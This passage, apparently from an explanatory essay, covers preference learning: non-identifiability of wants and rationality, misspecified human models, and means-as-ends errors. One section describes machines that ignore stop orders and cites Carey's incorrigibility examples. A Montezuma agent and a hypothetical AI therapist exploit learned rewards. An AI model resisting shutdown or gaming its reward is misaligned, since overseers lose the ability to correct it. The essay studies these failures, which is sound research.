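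The pairs (β, d) = (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −2) all predict that the person chooses cake 88 per cent of the time, because the product βd is 2 in each case and σ(2) is 0.88. Under (1, 2), the person much prefers cake and chooses fairly reliably. Under (2, 1), the preference is half as strong and the person is twice as reliable. Under (−1, −2), the person prefers salad but usually picks the wrong dish. Observing more meals would improve the estimate of the product, but it couldn't separate the three pairs.

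The difference between (1, 2) and (2, 1) matters only when a machine serves more than one person. If two people who each choose cake 88 per cent of the time both want the last slice, the machine cannot infer which of them wants it more.

Confusing (1, 2) with (−1, −2) is worse. Say that serving cake is worth 1 if the person wants cake and −1 if the person wants salad. Among the pairs that predict 88 per cent, let q be the share of the prior weight on those in which the person wants cake. The expected value of serving cake is

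q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

The machine should serve cake if q is above one half and salad if it is below. Since q comes entirely from the prior, the prior alone determines what the machine should do.

The prior does not have to be exact for this purpose, because any q above one half leads to the same dish. But that range shrinks when a mistake does more harm. If unwanted cake is worth −10, the expected value is 11q − 10, and the machine should serve cake only if q exceeds 0.91. Two machines, with q at 0.90 and 0.92, would then treat the same person differently on the same evidence.

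Even with a perfectly accurate prior, a machine can get some people wrong. Suppose that nine in ten of the people who choose cake 88 per cent of the time really want it, and that q is exactly 0.9. With the original payoffs, the machine serves cake to all of them, so out of a thousand people it gets 900 right and 100 wrong. It can't find out who the 100 are unless they differ in some other behaviour that the prior connects with wants. No machine with the same information could do better on average.

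### Some errors wash out and others stay

People often say that the choice of prior matters less and less as data accumulate. For many quantities this is true. Sosa and colleagues work through the standard case, in which a learner estimates an average from noisy measurements. If the prior and the noise both have a variance of 1, the learner's estimate after n observations with mean m is

(prior guess + n × m) / (1 + n)

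Suppose two learners estimate how many cups of coffee someone drinks a day. One starts with a guess of 2 and the other with 6, and the person drinks 3 on average. After one day on which the person drinks 3 cups, their estimates are 2.5 and 4.5. After 39 days, they differ by a tenth of a cup.

Now suppose the learners want to know how many cups the person would *like* to drink. One assumes that people drink as much coffee as they want. The other assumes that habit makes people drink two cups more than they want. They will soon agree that the person drinks three cups, but will keep disagreeing about whether the person wants three or one.

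The cake example shows both kinds of belief. Let d be 2 or −2 with equal probability, and let β be 1 or −1. Three learners differ only in the probability they give to β = 1, which means the person usually picks what they want. Each learner then watches the person choose cake several times in a row.

| Learner's belief | No choices seen | One cake | Two cakes | Three cakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants cake, if P(β = 1) is 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
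| Person wants cake, if P(β = 1) is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Person wants cake, if P(β = 1) is 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Next choice is cake, for all three learners | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The learners make identical predictions throughout, but after three choices they have reached firm and incompatible conclusions about what the person wants. Observing more cake choices will not resolve the disagreement. The learner whose prior favors human competence would serve cake, and the one whose prior favors incompetence would serve salad.

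The top row also shows that a learner can infer something about people's wants from their behaviour. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* that data can be informative about a non-identifiable quantity if the prior links it to a quantity that the data do identify. Here the data identify the product β × d, and a learner who thinks people are usually competent treats a positive product as evidence that d is positive. If the learner thinks β is equally likely to be positive or negative, there is no such link, and its belief stays at 0.50. Once the learner knows the product, more data do not change its belief about d.

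No learner in the table ever revises its probabilities for β. One that starts with a 90 per cent probability that the person is competent ends with 90 per cent. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) shows that this problem is general. If the data don't identify some of the unknowns, a Bayesian can still compute a posterior by giving all the unknowns a proper prior, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

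Statisticians have also worked out what happens with unlimited data. They call the set of all values that fit the data the identified set. In the cake example, it contains every pair (β, d) whose product is 2. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior converges on this set. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), in the limit the data determine only which values are in the set, and the posterior within it depends entirely on the prior. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) likewise finds that an informative prior shapes the posterior inside the set even as the amount of data grows without limit.

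One way to avoid relying on the prior is to report the whole identified set without judging which of its members is more likely. Economists can do this by publishing a range of estimates, but a machine that has to serve someone a meal can't, because the set includes both wanting cake and wanting salad.

Another way is to remove the ambiguity by assumption, for example by giving negative values of β zero probability. For models with a fixed number of parameters, Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification completely artificial. The assumption may still be reasonable, since most of us would assume that people who keep choosing cake are not trying to get salad. But the learner's confidence comes from the assumption, and would be just as high if the assumption were false.

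### Angels and gravity

Physicists could also invent rival theories that no data can separate, but this doesn't trouble them. Armstrong explains the difference in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* by imagining a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations describe. The two theories make the same predictions, so their relative probability never changes. Armstrong gives the angel theory a low prior because it is only one of many theories about what angels might do to particles. But the odds between the two theories make no practical difference, because a physicist could use either to launch a satellite.

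With preferences, however, two accounts may predict the same behaviour but imply opposite actions for a machine. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, drinking coffee is a mistake because the person would rather not need it to wake up, so a machine should help them drink less. On another, the mistake is not taking heroin, because the person would act as if they wanted it after trying it. Both accounts fit the behaviour if we adjust our assumptions about how the person is irrational.

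Another commenter pointed out that the angels would matter to anyone who cared about angels. Such a person might act differently under the two theories, and would give something up to stop others from changing their prior, even though the change would not affect any prediction. It seems better, then, to call an untestable difference harmless only if nobody's goals depend on it. A machine meant to serve people has a goal that depends on what they want.

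### Priors that favour competent planners

Building "people who choose cake usually want cake" into a prior already requires a judgement about people. A general-purpose prior would be more convenient, because anyone could write it down without knowing anything about humans. The obvious candidate, a simplicity prior, cannot separate a sensible pair from its reverse and may well favour degenerate pairs.

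A commenter on one of Armstrong's posts suggested favouring planners that are good at getting what they are told to want. We draw reward functions at random, with simple ones more likely, and score each planner p by the average reward it earns:

S(p) = Σ P(R) × V(p(R), R)

V(p(R), R) is the total reward, as measured by R, that p's policy for R earns. The prior probability of p is proportional to exp(k × S(p)), where k sets how strongly the prior favours competence. The commenter called this an evolutionary prior, because planners that tend to earn more reward are more likely to exist.

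Suppose a person faces ten choices, each between an option worth 1 and an option worth −1. Either option is equally likely to be the better one. A fully rational planner scores 10. An indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever the reward, is right half the time on average and so scores 0 on average. A planner that gets one particular choice wrong and the other nine right scores 8, and its reverse, which gets only that one choice right, scores −8.

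If k is 1, the planner with one flaw is about 3,000 times as probable as an indifferent one and about nine million times as probable as its own reverse. The proposal therefore makes two of the degenerate pairs, "wants nothing" and "dislikes everything they do", very improbable. It also removes the ambiguity of sign, which simplicity cannot do.

This prior does not rule out the planner-reward pair in which people want exactly what they do. A fully rational planner rewarded for following π produces π, and no planner has a higher score. In the example, the prior makes this planner about seven times as probable as the one with a single flaw. Either option could be the better one in each of the ten choices, so there are 1,024 possible reward functions. If they are all equally likely at the start, the learner will conclude that the person's one mistake was probably something they wanted.

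The proposal is also a version of Boltzmann rationality, applied to whole policies instead of single choices, if there are finitely many reward functions and every planner is allowed. A planner is a table that lists a policy for each reward function, and its score is a sum with one term per row. The exponential of that sum is a product with one factor per row, so drawing a whole planner from this prior is the same as drawing each row independently. The probability that someone with reward function R follows policy π is then proportional to exp(k × P(R) × V(π, R)). This model treats mistakes as random noise, so a machine that uses it tends to interpret a consistent bias as a preference.

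The evolutionary argument for the prior is also weak. Evolution favoured planners that led to surviving offspring, which is different from being good at pursuing randomly drawn goals. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related idea, that many biases might be sensible uses of limited brainpower in the environments of our ancestors. They object that this approach would be extremely hard to carry out and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

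Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that handles more of the degenerate pairs. It asks whether a policy achieves something difficult for a goal that is easy to state. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some goal U and some set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that serves U at least as well satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g

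K is the length of the shortest description, and D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a Solomonoff prior. Another version also counts computing time and memory. This matters in chess, where the rules and the aim of the game fit on a page, but a program that plays very well in a reasonable time is much longer.

All three degenerate explanations score badly on this measure. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including very short ones, so g cannot be positive. If the goal is to do exactly what π does, describing the goal takes about as long as describing π, so g is about zero. If the goal is the opposite of what the person competently pursues, the person does so badly at it that some very short policy would do at least as well.

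Harder cases remain, such as Armstrong's chess program that tries hard to keep its bishops. The measure may classify this behaviour as a goal or a bug regardless of whether the programmer made a mistake. Suppose the shortest program that wins as often takes 100,000 bits, and the shortest that also protects its bishops as well takes 100,030. Stating the goal "win" takes 1,000 bits. If adding "and keep the bishops" takes another 20 bits, the measure favours the goal interpretation by 10 bits, but if it takes another 40, the measure favours the bug interpretation by 10 bits.

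When a commenter objected that different goals can lead to the same best policy, Kosoy answered that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the person's unknown goal, for instance by working out what the person would do with more computing power. She does not claim that the measure recovers the exact goal. She conjectured that if a policy is intelligent enough, any two goals that explain it well will lead to nearly the same behaviour. She later said that her formal statement of this conjecture was probably false, though another version might hold.

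Armstrong claims in *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* that a simple definition cannot tell biases from preferences without some link to people's own judgments. He adds that the key question is how far this is true. The chess example supports him on close cases, but Kosoy's measure suggests that a simple definition can at least rule out the absurd ones.

### Are roughly right values good enough?

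In a comment on Armstrong's *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Donald Hobson similarly argued that we can deduce non-trivial values if we assume that human values are simple and that human behaviour is quite good at fulfilling them. Armstrong replied, "And you will deduce them wrong." In his view, assuming simple values pushes a learner towards concluding that people have no preferences, and treating competence as noisy rationality goes badly wrong because people's mistakes are systematic. A full account of human biases might work, but only because whoever wrote it would already have done the hard part.

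Hobson then made a weaker claim. He expected the values to be correlated with the real ones, but not correct. A machine that pursued them might produce drugged brains in vats, which is not what we want but is closer to it than a universe full of paperclips. He suggested measuring human competence by ranking all possible actions by how good they are for the person and seeing how high people's actual choices rank. Armstrong disagreed again. He thought noisy rationality with a limit on its complexity would still lead to values Hobson would call meaningless, and said he was trying to think of a way to test this.

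A small calculation supports Hobson on this point. Suppose someone chooses coffee on 88 mornings out of 100. If people are noisily rational, a person who wants nothing chooses at random, and the exact sequence of choices has probability 2^−100. If the person wants coffee and β × d is 2, the probability is about 2^−53. Even if "wants coffee" takes 20 more bits to describe than "wants nothing", it is still favoured by 27 bits, or odds of more than a hundred million to one. A preference for simplicity favours "wants nothing" when an indifferent planner can produce all the behaviour, and assuming competence rules out such a planner.

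But the calculation also supports Armstrong's complaint about noisy rationality, because it gives the same answer for someone who enjoys coffee and for someone who wishes they could do without it. A high correlation between inferred and real values also doesn't guarantee a good result when a machine acts on the inferred ones. Suppose a person chooses well in nine kinds of situation, picking the better option 88 per cent of the time, and has an addiction in the tenth, where they pick the drug 99 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 2 for the ordinary choices and 4.6 for the drug. A learner that assumes the same β throughout will infer that the person wants the drug more than twice as strongly as anything else. If it can give the person more of only one thing, it will choose the drug, even though it is right about the other nine kinds of situation.

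People do better than this when they interpret one another, although the theorems apply to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation. Armstrong gives the example of a company that wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. Clickbait is roughly what people are likely to click on but would not really want to see, so a record of clicks cannot define it. The programmers choose examples, train a network on them, label the doubtful cases and correct what look like errors. At each step they rely on their own sense of what other people want, even when they think they are only fixing bugs. Armstrong considers this largely legitimate, because evolution has given people very similar assumptions about each other. He expects it to go wrong when the system meets new kinds of material, or when the programmers'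 assumptions differ from the users'.

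## What happens when a hand-written prior is slightly wrong?

Programmers who label clickbait leave most of their assumptions about other people unstated. Some researchers have instead written such assumptions into a learner's prior as equations. Since observing more behaviour cannot correct these assumptions, we need to know how much harm a small mistake in them does.

### Temptation at the doughnut shop

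In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides a reward's value by, for example, one plus the delay in days. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

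The study used imaginary diners walking through a small grid. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop and she ends up there instead. Another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her walk is inefficient whichever food she prefers. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

The same wants can produce both walks. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at the café 12. One doughnut shop is five steps away, and another is six steps away on the short route to the café. The café is eight steps away by the short route and ten by the long one. At the start, the nearer shop is worth 6/6 = 1.00, the farther shop 6/7 = 0.86, the café by the short route 12/9 = 1.33, and the café by the long route 12/11 = 1.09. Alice sets off for the café by the short route. But at the door of the farther shop, the doughnut is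 worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, only 12/3 = 4. She didn't foresee this, and she goes in. Beth knows at the start that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.86 to her then, so she takes the long route.

The learner's prior covered what a diner wants and believes, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how noisy their choices are. From Alice's walk, the learner concluded that either her choices were very noisy or she had failed to foresee the temptation and liked the café better, but only moderately. In the second case, with the numbers above, the café has to be worth between 9 and 18, because she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop if it were worth less and walked past the doughnuts if it were worth more.

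Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three outings by one diner, who ate doughnuts twice and once took Beth's detour to the café. A learner whose model left out time inconsistency inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise. The learner whose model included it put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59 per cent. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent said the diner preferred the café.

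That narrow majority has a margin of error of seven points, so it is weak evidence that people agree with the more elaborate learner. Another experiment gives better evidence that people think about temptation at all. In it, 120 people rated explanations for the walks of diners who had gone to the café before. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. Without that history, the more popular explanations were ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as the diner not knowing that a noodle shop on the way was closed.

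The 59 per cent figure also depended on the prior, and it rose when the researchers chose a prior that made very noisy choices less likely. The diners were fictional, so nobody could check which answer was right. The experiments therefore show that a hand-written prior can reproduce human judgements in a simple case, but not that those judgements are correct. Evans and colleagues listed finding a standard other than human judgements as a priority.

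### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

The learner that ignored temptation made a common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, that people's mistakes are random noise. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this assumption on simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the learner's inferences about what people wanted far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the only reward they can see, missing a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

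Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors of this kind do no harm. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes people have, and let g be their real one. The learner observes g(R) and settles on some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate count R′ as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as R. Provided that f would give a good enough answer if it were the real planner, the wrong assumption is harmless exactly when

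g(R) = f(t(R))

for some transformation t that never changes the ranking. In other words, real people must behave just as the imagined people would if they had equivalent wants.

Suppose a learner assumes that β, the reliability of people's choices, is 2 when it is really 1. The learner will infer rewards half as large as the real ones, because with β at 2 those would produce the same choices. The ranking of the rewards stays the same, so the error is harmless, at least for a machine that serves only one person. But if β is really −1, the learner will get the person's preferences backwards.

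An error about patience can also reverse the preferences a learner infers. Suppose someone can choose a biscuit today, worth 1, or cake tomorrow, worth 2, and values anything that comes tomorrow at 40 per cent of its worth today. The cake is then worth 0.8 today. If β is 1, the log-odds of choosing the biscuit are 0.2, so the person picks it 55 per cent of the time. A learner that has the correct β and biscuit value, but assumes 90 per cent instead of 40, solves 1 − 0.9v = 0.2 for the cake's value v and gets 0.89. It infers that the person prefers biscuits to cake, and would serve the biscuit if it could serve either one today.

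### Hong and colleagues against Skalse and Abate

No model of human behaviour will meet that condition exactly, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a fairly optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from real behaviour. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its predicted probability, and it is zero for a perfect model.

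Hong and colleagues' first theorem concerns continuous actions. For any set of observations and any divergence above zero between the learner's model and people's actual behavior, people might behave in a way that makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible. For example, a learner might see someone set a dial to 0.3172 without knowing that people with quite different wants have an odd habit of choosing almost exactly that setting. If the habit makes settings in a band covering one millionth of the dial's range a hundred times as likely, it affects about one choice in ten thousand and adds less than 0.0005 to the divergence. But the learner's only observation falls in that band, so a learner that knew of the habit would draw a very different conclusion. Hong and colleagues consider such cases contrived and unlikely in practice.

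They prove a more encouraging result for behaviour that responds smoothly to reward. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. In that case

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. Because the bound applies to the square, halving the guaranteed error takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

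Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose people choose among five actions, rewards never exceed 1, and the learner assumes people's discount factor is 0.9 when it is actually 0.8. The bound on the divergence is then 50. A model that predicted all five actions with equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6, so the bound is useless in this case.

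Their experiments were more reassuring. In simulations of people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events, errors in the inferred reward stayed in proportion to errors in the model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the inferred reward steadily improved. However, the learner had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a learner with the correct model of behaviour could identify a single reward function from the data, which excludes cases where several reward functions fit equally well even when the planner is known.

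They found the same pattern with simulated players who were still learning the game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for some methods of inferring what such a learner wants and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, disagree with the optimistic reading and conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". They object that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by the plain distance between their numbers. By that measure, rewards of 1 and 100 for the same outcome are far apart, although they may lead to the same behaviour. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close, although they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate's own measure removes differences that do not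 affect the ranking of policies, rescales what remains to a standard size, and then takes half the distance. The result is 0 for rewards that rank policies the same way and 1 for opposite rewards. They add that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity usually holds, and that Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

A small example shows how far the choice of error measure explains the disagreement. Suppose someone would choose tea over coffee 51 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.04. A slight habit of choosing the first item on the menu, here coffee, lowers that to 49 per cent, or −0.04. A learner that doesn't account for the habit infers a preference for coffee. The divergence between the two sets of choice probabilities is only 0.0008. The inferred reward is off by 0.08, which is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, but because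 the preference is reversed, the error is the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's.

A person who is nearly indifferent loses little by getting the wrong drink. But someone who badly wants tea and barely looks at the menu could also choose each drink about half the time, and that person loses a lot. When a machine can't distinguish the two cases, it would be prudent to use the stricter measure.

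### Treating means as ends

The harm also depends on what a machine does with the reward it has inferred. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a slight error can lead to the worst possible policy. In the paper's example, the machine wrongly treats part of the value of getting closer to a goal as something the person wants in itself.

The example has three states. The machine spends most of its time in the common state, which gives no reward. Each time it chooses "move" there, it has a small chance ε of reaching the means state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. From the means state it can stay or move on to the end state, which gives a large reward M. From the end state it always returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

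Let M be 100 and ε be 0.05. If the machine always moves, it spends 20 steps on average in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 in 22 steps, an average of 4.5 per step. If it goes to the means and stays there, it earns −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

Being at the means is still valuable, because the end is only one step away. We can measure the value of a state by how much more the machine can expect to earn from there than from the common state, after subtracting the average of 4.5 per step. This gives 0 for the common state, 90 for the means and 95.5 for the end. Now suppose the machine's reward is a blend of the true reward and this value, with a share w of value:

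blended reward = (1 − w) × reward + w × value

At the means this comes to 91w − 1, and at the end to 100 − 4.5w.

| Share of value, w | Blended reward at the means | Blended average if it always moves | Blended average if it stays at the means | True average of the policy it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 4.50 | −1.00 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 3.55 | 4.70 | 3.55 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 8.10 | 4.89 | 8.10 | −1 |

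With a share of 5 per cent, the error doesn't change what the machine does, but above about 6.3 per cent the machine stays at the means forever. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, a share of just over 1 per cent is enough. By the theorem, for any minimum share of value, however small, the machine picks the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough, so no level of accuracy short of perfection is safe in every version of this environment.

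Marklund and colleagues also explain how a common training method can produce such a blend. People watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the method assumes they judge each clip by the total reward within it. But people also care about where a clip leads. If each clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function, up to a constant. In the example, the machine then picks the worst policy even if M is only 1.06. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value.

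Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with Atari games, where an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It may keep prompting one-minute successes and never cure anyone, because cured patients stop coming and no longer generate reward.

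The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too narrow for real settings. They expect problems when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in an unpleasant but promising state.

A much larger error of another type does no harm in the same example. Suppose the machine replaces the reward with a score for how far each action falls short of the best one. Moving on from the means then scores 0 and staying scores −5.5, so the machine moves on. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward of this kind preserves the best policies if it is exact, though agents trained on approximate versions did poorly.

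### When a machine ignores an order to stop

Someone who saw a machine stuck at the means could tell it to stop. A machine that is uncertain about people's wants has a reason to obey, because the order is evidence that it has misunderstood them. That reason weakens as the machine grows more confident.

Suppose a machine is 99 per cent sure that its plan is good and believes that people give the wrong order 5 per cent of the time. An order to stop divides the odds that the plan is good by 19, from 99:1 to about 5:1, so the machine carries on. A second, independent order would make it stop. If it began 99.99 per cent sure, it would need four. If its prior gives no weight to what the person actually cares about, no number of orders will stop it, and it will only become more convinced that the person gives bad orders.

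In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that follows every order literally. But the robot performed worse when it had the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are. They concluded that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

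Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which programming errors in the set of possible reward functions remove a machine's incentive to shut down on command. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the machine treats people's behaviour and instructions as evidence about a reward that it shares with them but does not know. Carey argued that a machine's obedience should depend on something smaller than an entire prior, such as a single module that engineers have verified. This seems right, because an error in the prior could otherwise disable the safeguard against that error.

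### Fitting people to the model

Developers could get people to answer more like the model, instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour.) In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught people these rules and asked them to compare pairs of short paths.

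Most training methods assume that people judge a path by its partial return, the points earned along it. People might instead judge it by regret, which is how far the decisions fall short of the best ones. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the destination may be preferred under partial return but not under regret. The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other, then checked whether the reward learned from their answers led to better play than the reward learned from a control group.

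| What the researchers changed | People per group | Did answers shift significantly towards the intended rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both rules | Yes, for both |
| Taught people the rule in the same game | 10 | Yes, for both rules | For regret, but not for partial return |
| Taught people the rule in a different game | 10 | For partial return only | Yes, for both |
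| Reworded the question | 9 | For partial return only | Yes, for both |
| Reworded the question in a game with chance events | 10 | No | Mixed |

Rewording the question is the easiest of these methods. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage preferences based on partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage preferences based on regret. The effects were small. In the game with chance events, people were asked which path they would rather start with. This was meant to make them consider where each path led, but the only significant shift it caused was towards regret.

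Most of the groups were tiny, and the researchers could check the results only because they had told people what to want, which a developer trying to find out what people want can't do. Still, the studies suggest that the usual assumption, that people choose by partial return, is a poor starting point. In the two-game experiment, untrained people's choices fit the regret model better than trained people's choices fit the partial return model.

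The studies also show that a better model of how people answer does not always give a better estimate of what they want. People who learned partial return in the same game followed it much more closely than the control group, yet the reward inferred from their answers was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to an identifiability problem: even answers that follow the rule can leave the reward undetermined. Hong and colleagues assumed this problem does not occur, so the improvement they found with better models may not hold when it does.

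### How accurate do the assumptions have to be?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that no accuracy figure for a model of people's wants, such as 99 per cent, is high enough to rule out the worst outcome in every world. The paper considers a machine that agrees with people about the value of all but a certain share of the possible states of the world, and that can bring about whichever state it values most. If people regard no state as perfect, a single disagreement can be enough for the machine to bring about the worst one.

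Their example is a railway junction with two switches, and so four settings. People rate three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A machine could give the first three the same ratings but rate the collision at 1. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, so a machine could rate 99.9 per cent of them correctly and still choose a crash. The theorem shows only that such a machine is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. It also assumes unlimited power to optimise, and a weaker machine might never find the setting it rates wrongly.

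A rough prior can therefore be good enough when there is little to infer and the machine has little power to act on a mistake, as in Lunar Lander. For a powerful machine, the type of error matters more than its size. Misjudging β by a factor of two leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but treating even a few per cent of the value of a means as value for its own sake can lead to the worst policy available. Designers would have to compare a prior with how people really turn wants into choices to tell which type of error it contains, and if they knew how people do this, they would have written it into the prior.

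## Can a machine learn the prior by watching people?

If a machine could learn a preference prior by watching people, nobody would have to write one by hand. People seem to do something like this. A colleague can often tell that you want to leave a meeting, and you would admit it if asked. The theorem applies to colleagues too, so they must be relying on a prior they already had.

Armstrong traces this prior to the empathy machinery that evolution gave people. In his model, an empathy module, E, estimates what someone wants from what they do, and a prediction module, P, uses that estimate to predict what they will do next. Both vary little from person to person. Suppose H and J both know the history h of a third person, K, and K also knows their own private thoughts, which makes a fuller history h′. All three will reach similar conclusions about what K wants:

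E(H, h) ≈ E(J, h) ≈ E(K, h′)

This explains why people usually agree with others' guesses about what they want, and why those guesses help predict behaviour, but neither fact shows that the guesses are right. If everyone's empathy module made the same mistake, people would still agree. And because P evolved alongside E, it could make good predictions from estimates that were consistently wrong, just as a sailor can navigate by a compass whose needle points south. Armstrong also expects the modules to fail in unusual situations, for example with people who have modified their own minds.

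In a July 2020 talk, Armstrong also concluded that a machine cannot deduce human theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want, merely by observing humans. If it could, it could apply this ability to the same behaviour and find out what people want, which the theorem rules out.

People's behaviour includes what they say about one another. A machine that watches a guest shiver and a host close the window could learn to predict that the host will say the guest was cold. With enough data, it could reproduce the judgements people make using the human prior for almost any scene. But it could not learn from observation alone that those judgements are true, so it would need a further assumption before it could use them as its own preference prior.

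### Learning about one bag from the others

Hierarchical Bayes is a standard statistical method for learning a prior from data. The learner starts with a hyperprior, a prior over priors, and uses data from many similar cases to work out which prior fits them. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) used this method in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* to explain how children can learn so much from a few examples.

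Their main illustration comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest of that bag is black too. One marble would normally be weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but they have learned from the earlier bags that each bag has a single colour.

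In the model, β is the share of black marbles across all the bags, and α measures how mixed each bag is. When α is small, each bag has nearly one colour, and when it is large, each bag resembles the whole collection. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, this is 95 per cent. If α is 10 and β is 0.25, it is 32 per cent. The learner estimates both numbers from the earlier bags. When Kemp and colleagues fixed the two numbers in advance, seeing twenty other bags did not change the learner's predictions about a new one.

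People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked people to imagine meeting one member of an invented island tribe, who was brown and obese. People concluded that most of the tribe was brown but estimated that far fewer were obese, explaining that skin colour varies less within a tribe than weight does. Kemp and colleagues got the same pattern from their model after giving it data on twenty other tribes.

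Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how much data this kind of learning takes. His learner faces many related tasks, such as recognising each of several thousand written characters, and looks for a set of features that helps with all of them. For a given accuracy, the number of examples it needs for each task grows at most in proportion to

k + W/n

where k is the number of features, W is the number of adjustable parameters that define them, and n is the number of tasks. Suppose k is 10 and W is 100,000. Ignoring constants, a learner with one task needs about 100,000 examples, while a learner with a thousand tasks needs only 110 for each. Baxter also proved that features learned from enough tasks will probably work on new tasks of the same kind. In practice, far fewer tasks may be enough than his bounds require. In one experiment, features with several hundred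 thousand parameters, trained on only 400 Japanese characters, worked for about 2,600 others.

### The threat of a regress

Learning the prior from data may only move the difficulty, because the learner then needs a hyperprior, and learning that would require yet another prior above it. Baxter asked whether he had merely replaced the problem of choosing the right bias with the equally hard problem of choosing the right "hyper-bias". He answered that the new problem is often much easier. For example, someone who has no idea which features identify a written character can still specify that useful features exist and supply a flexible network that can represent them.

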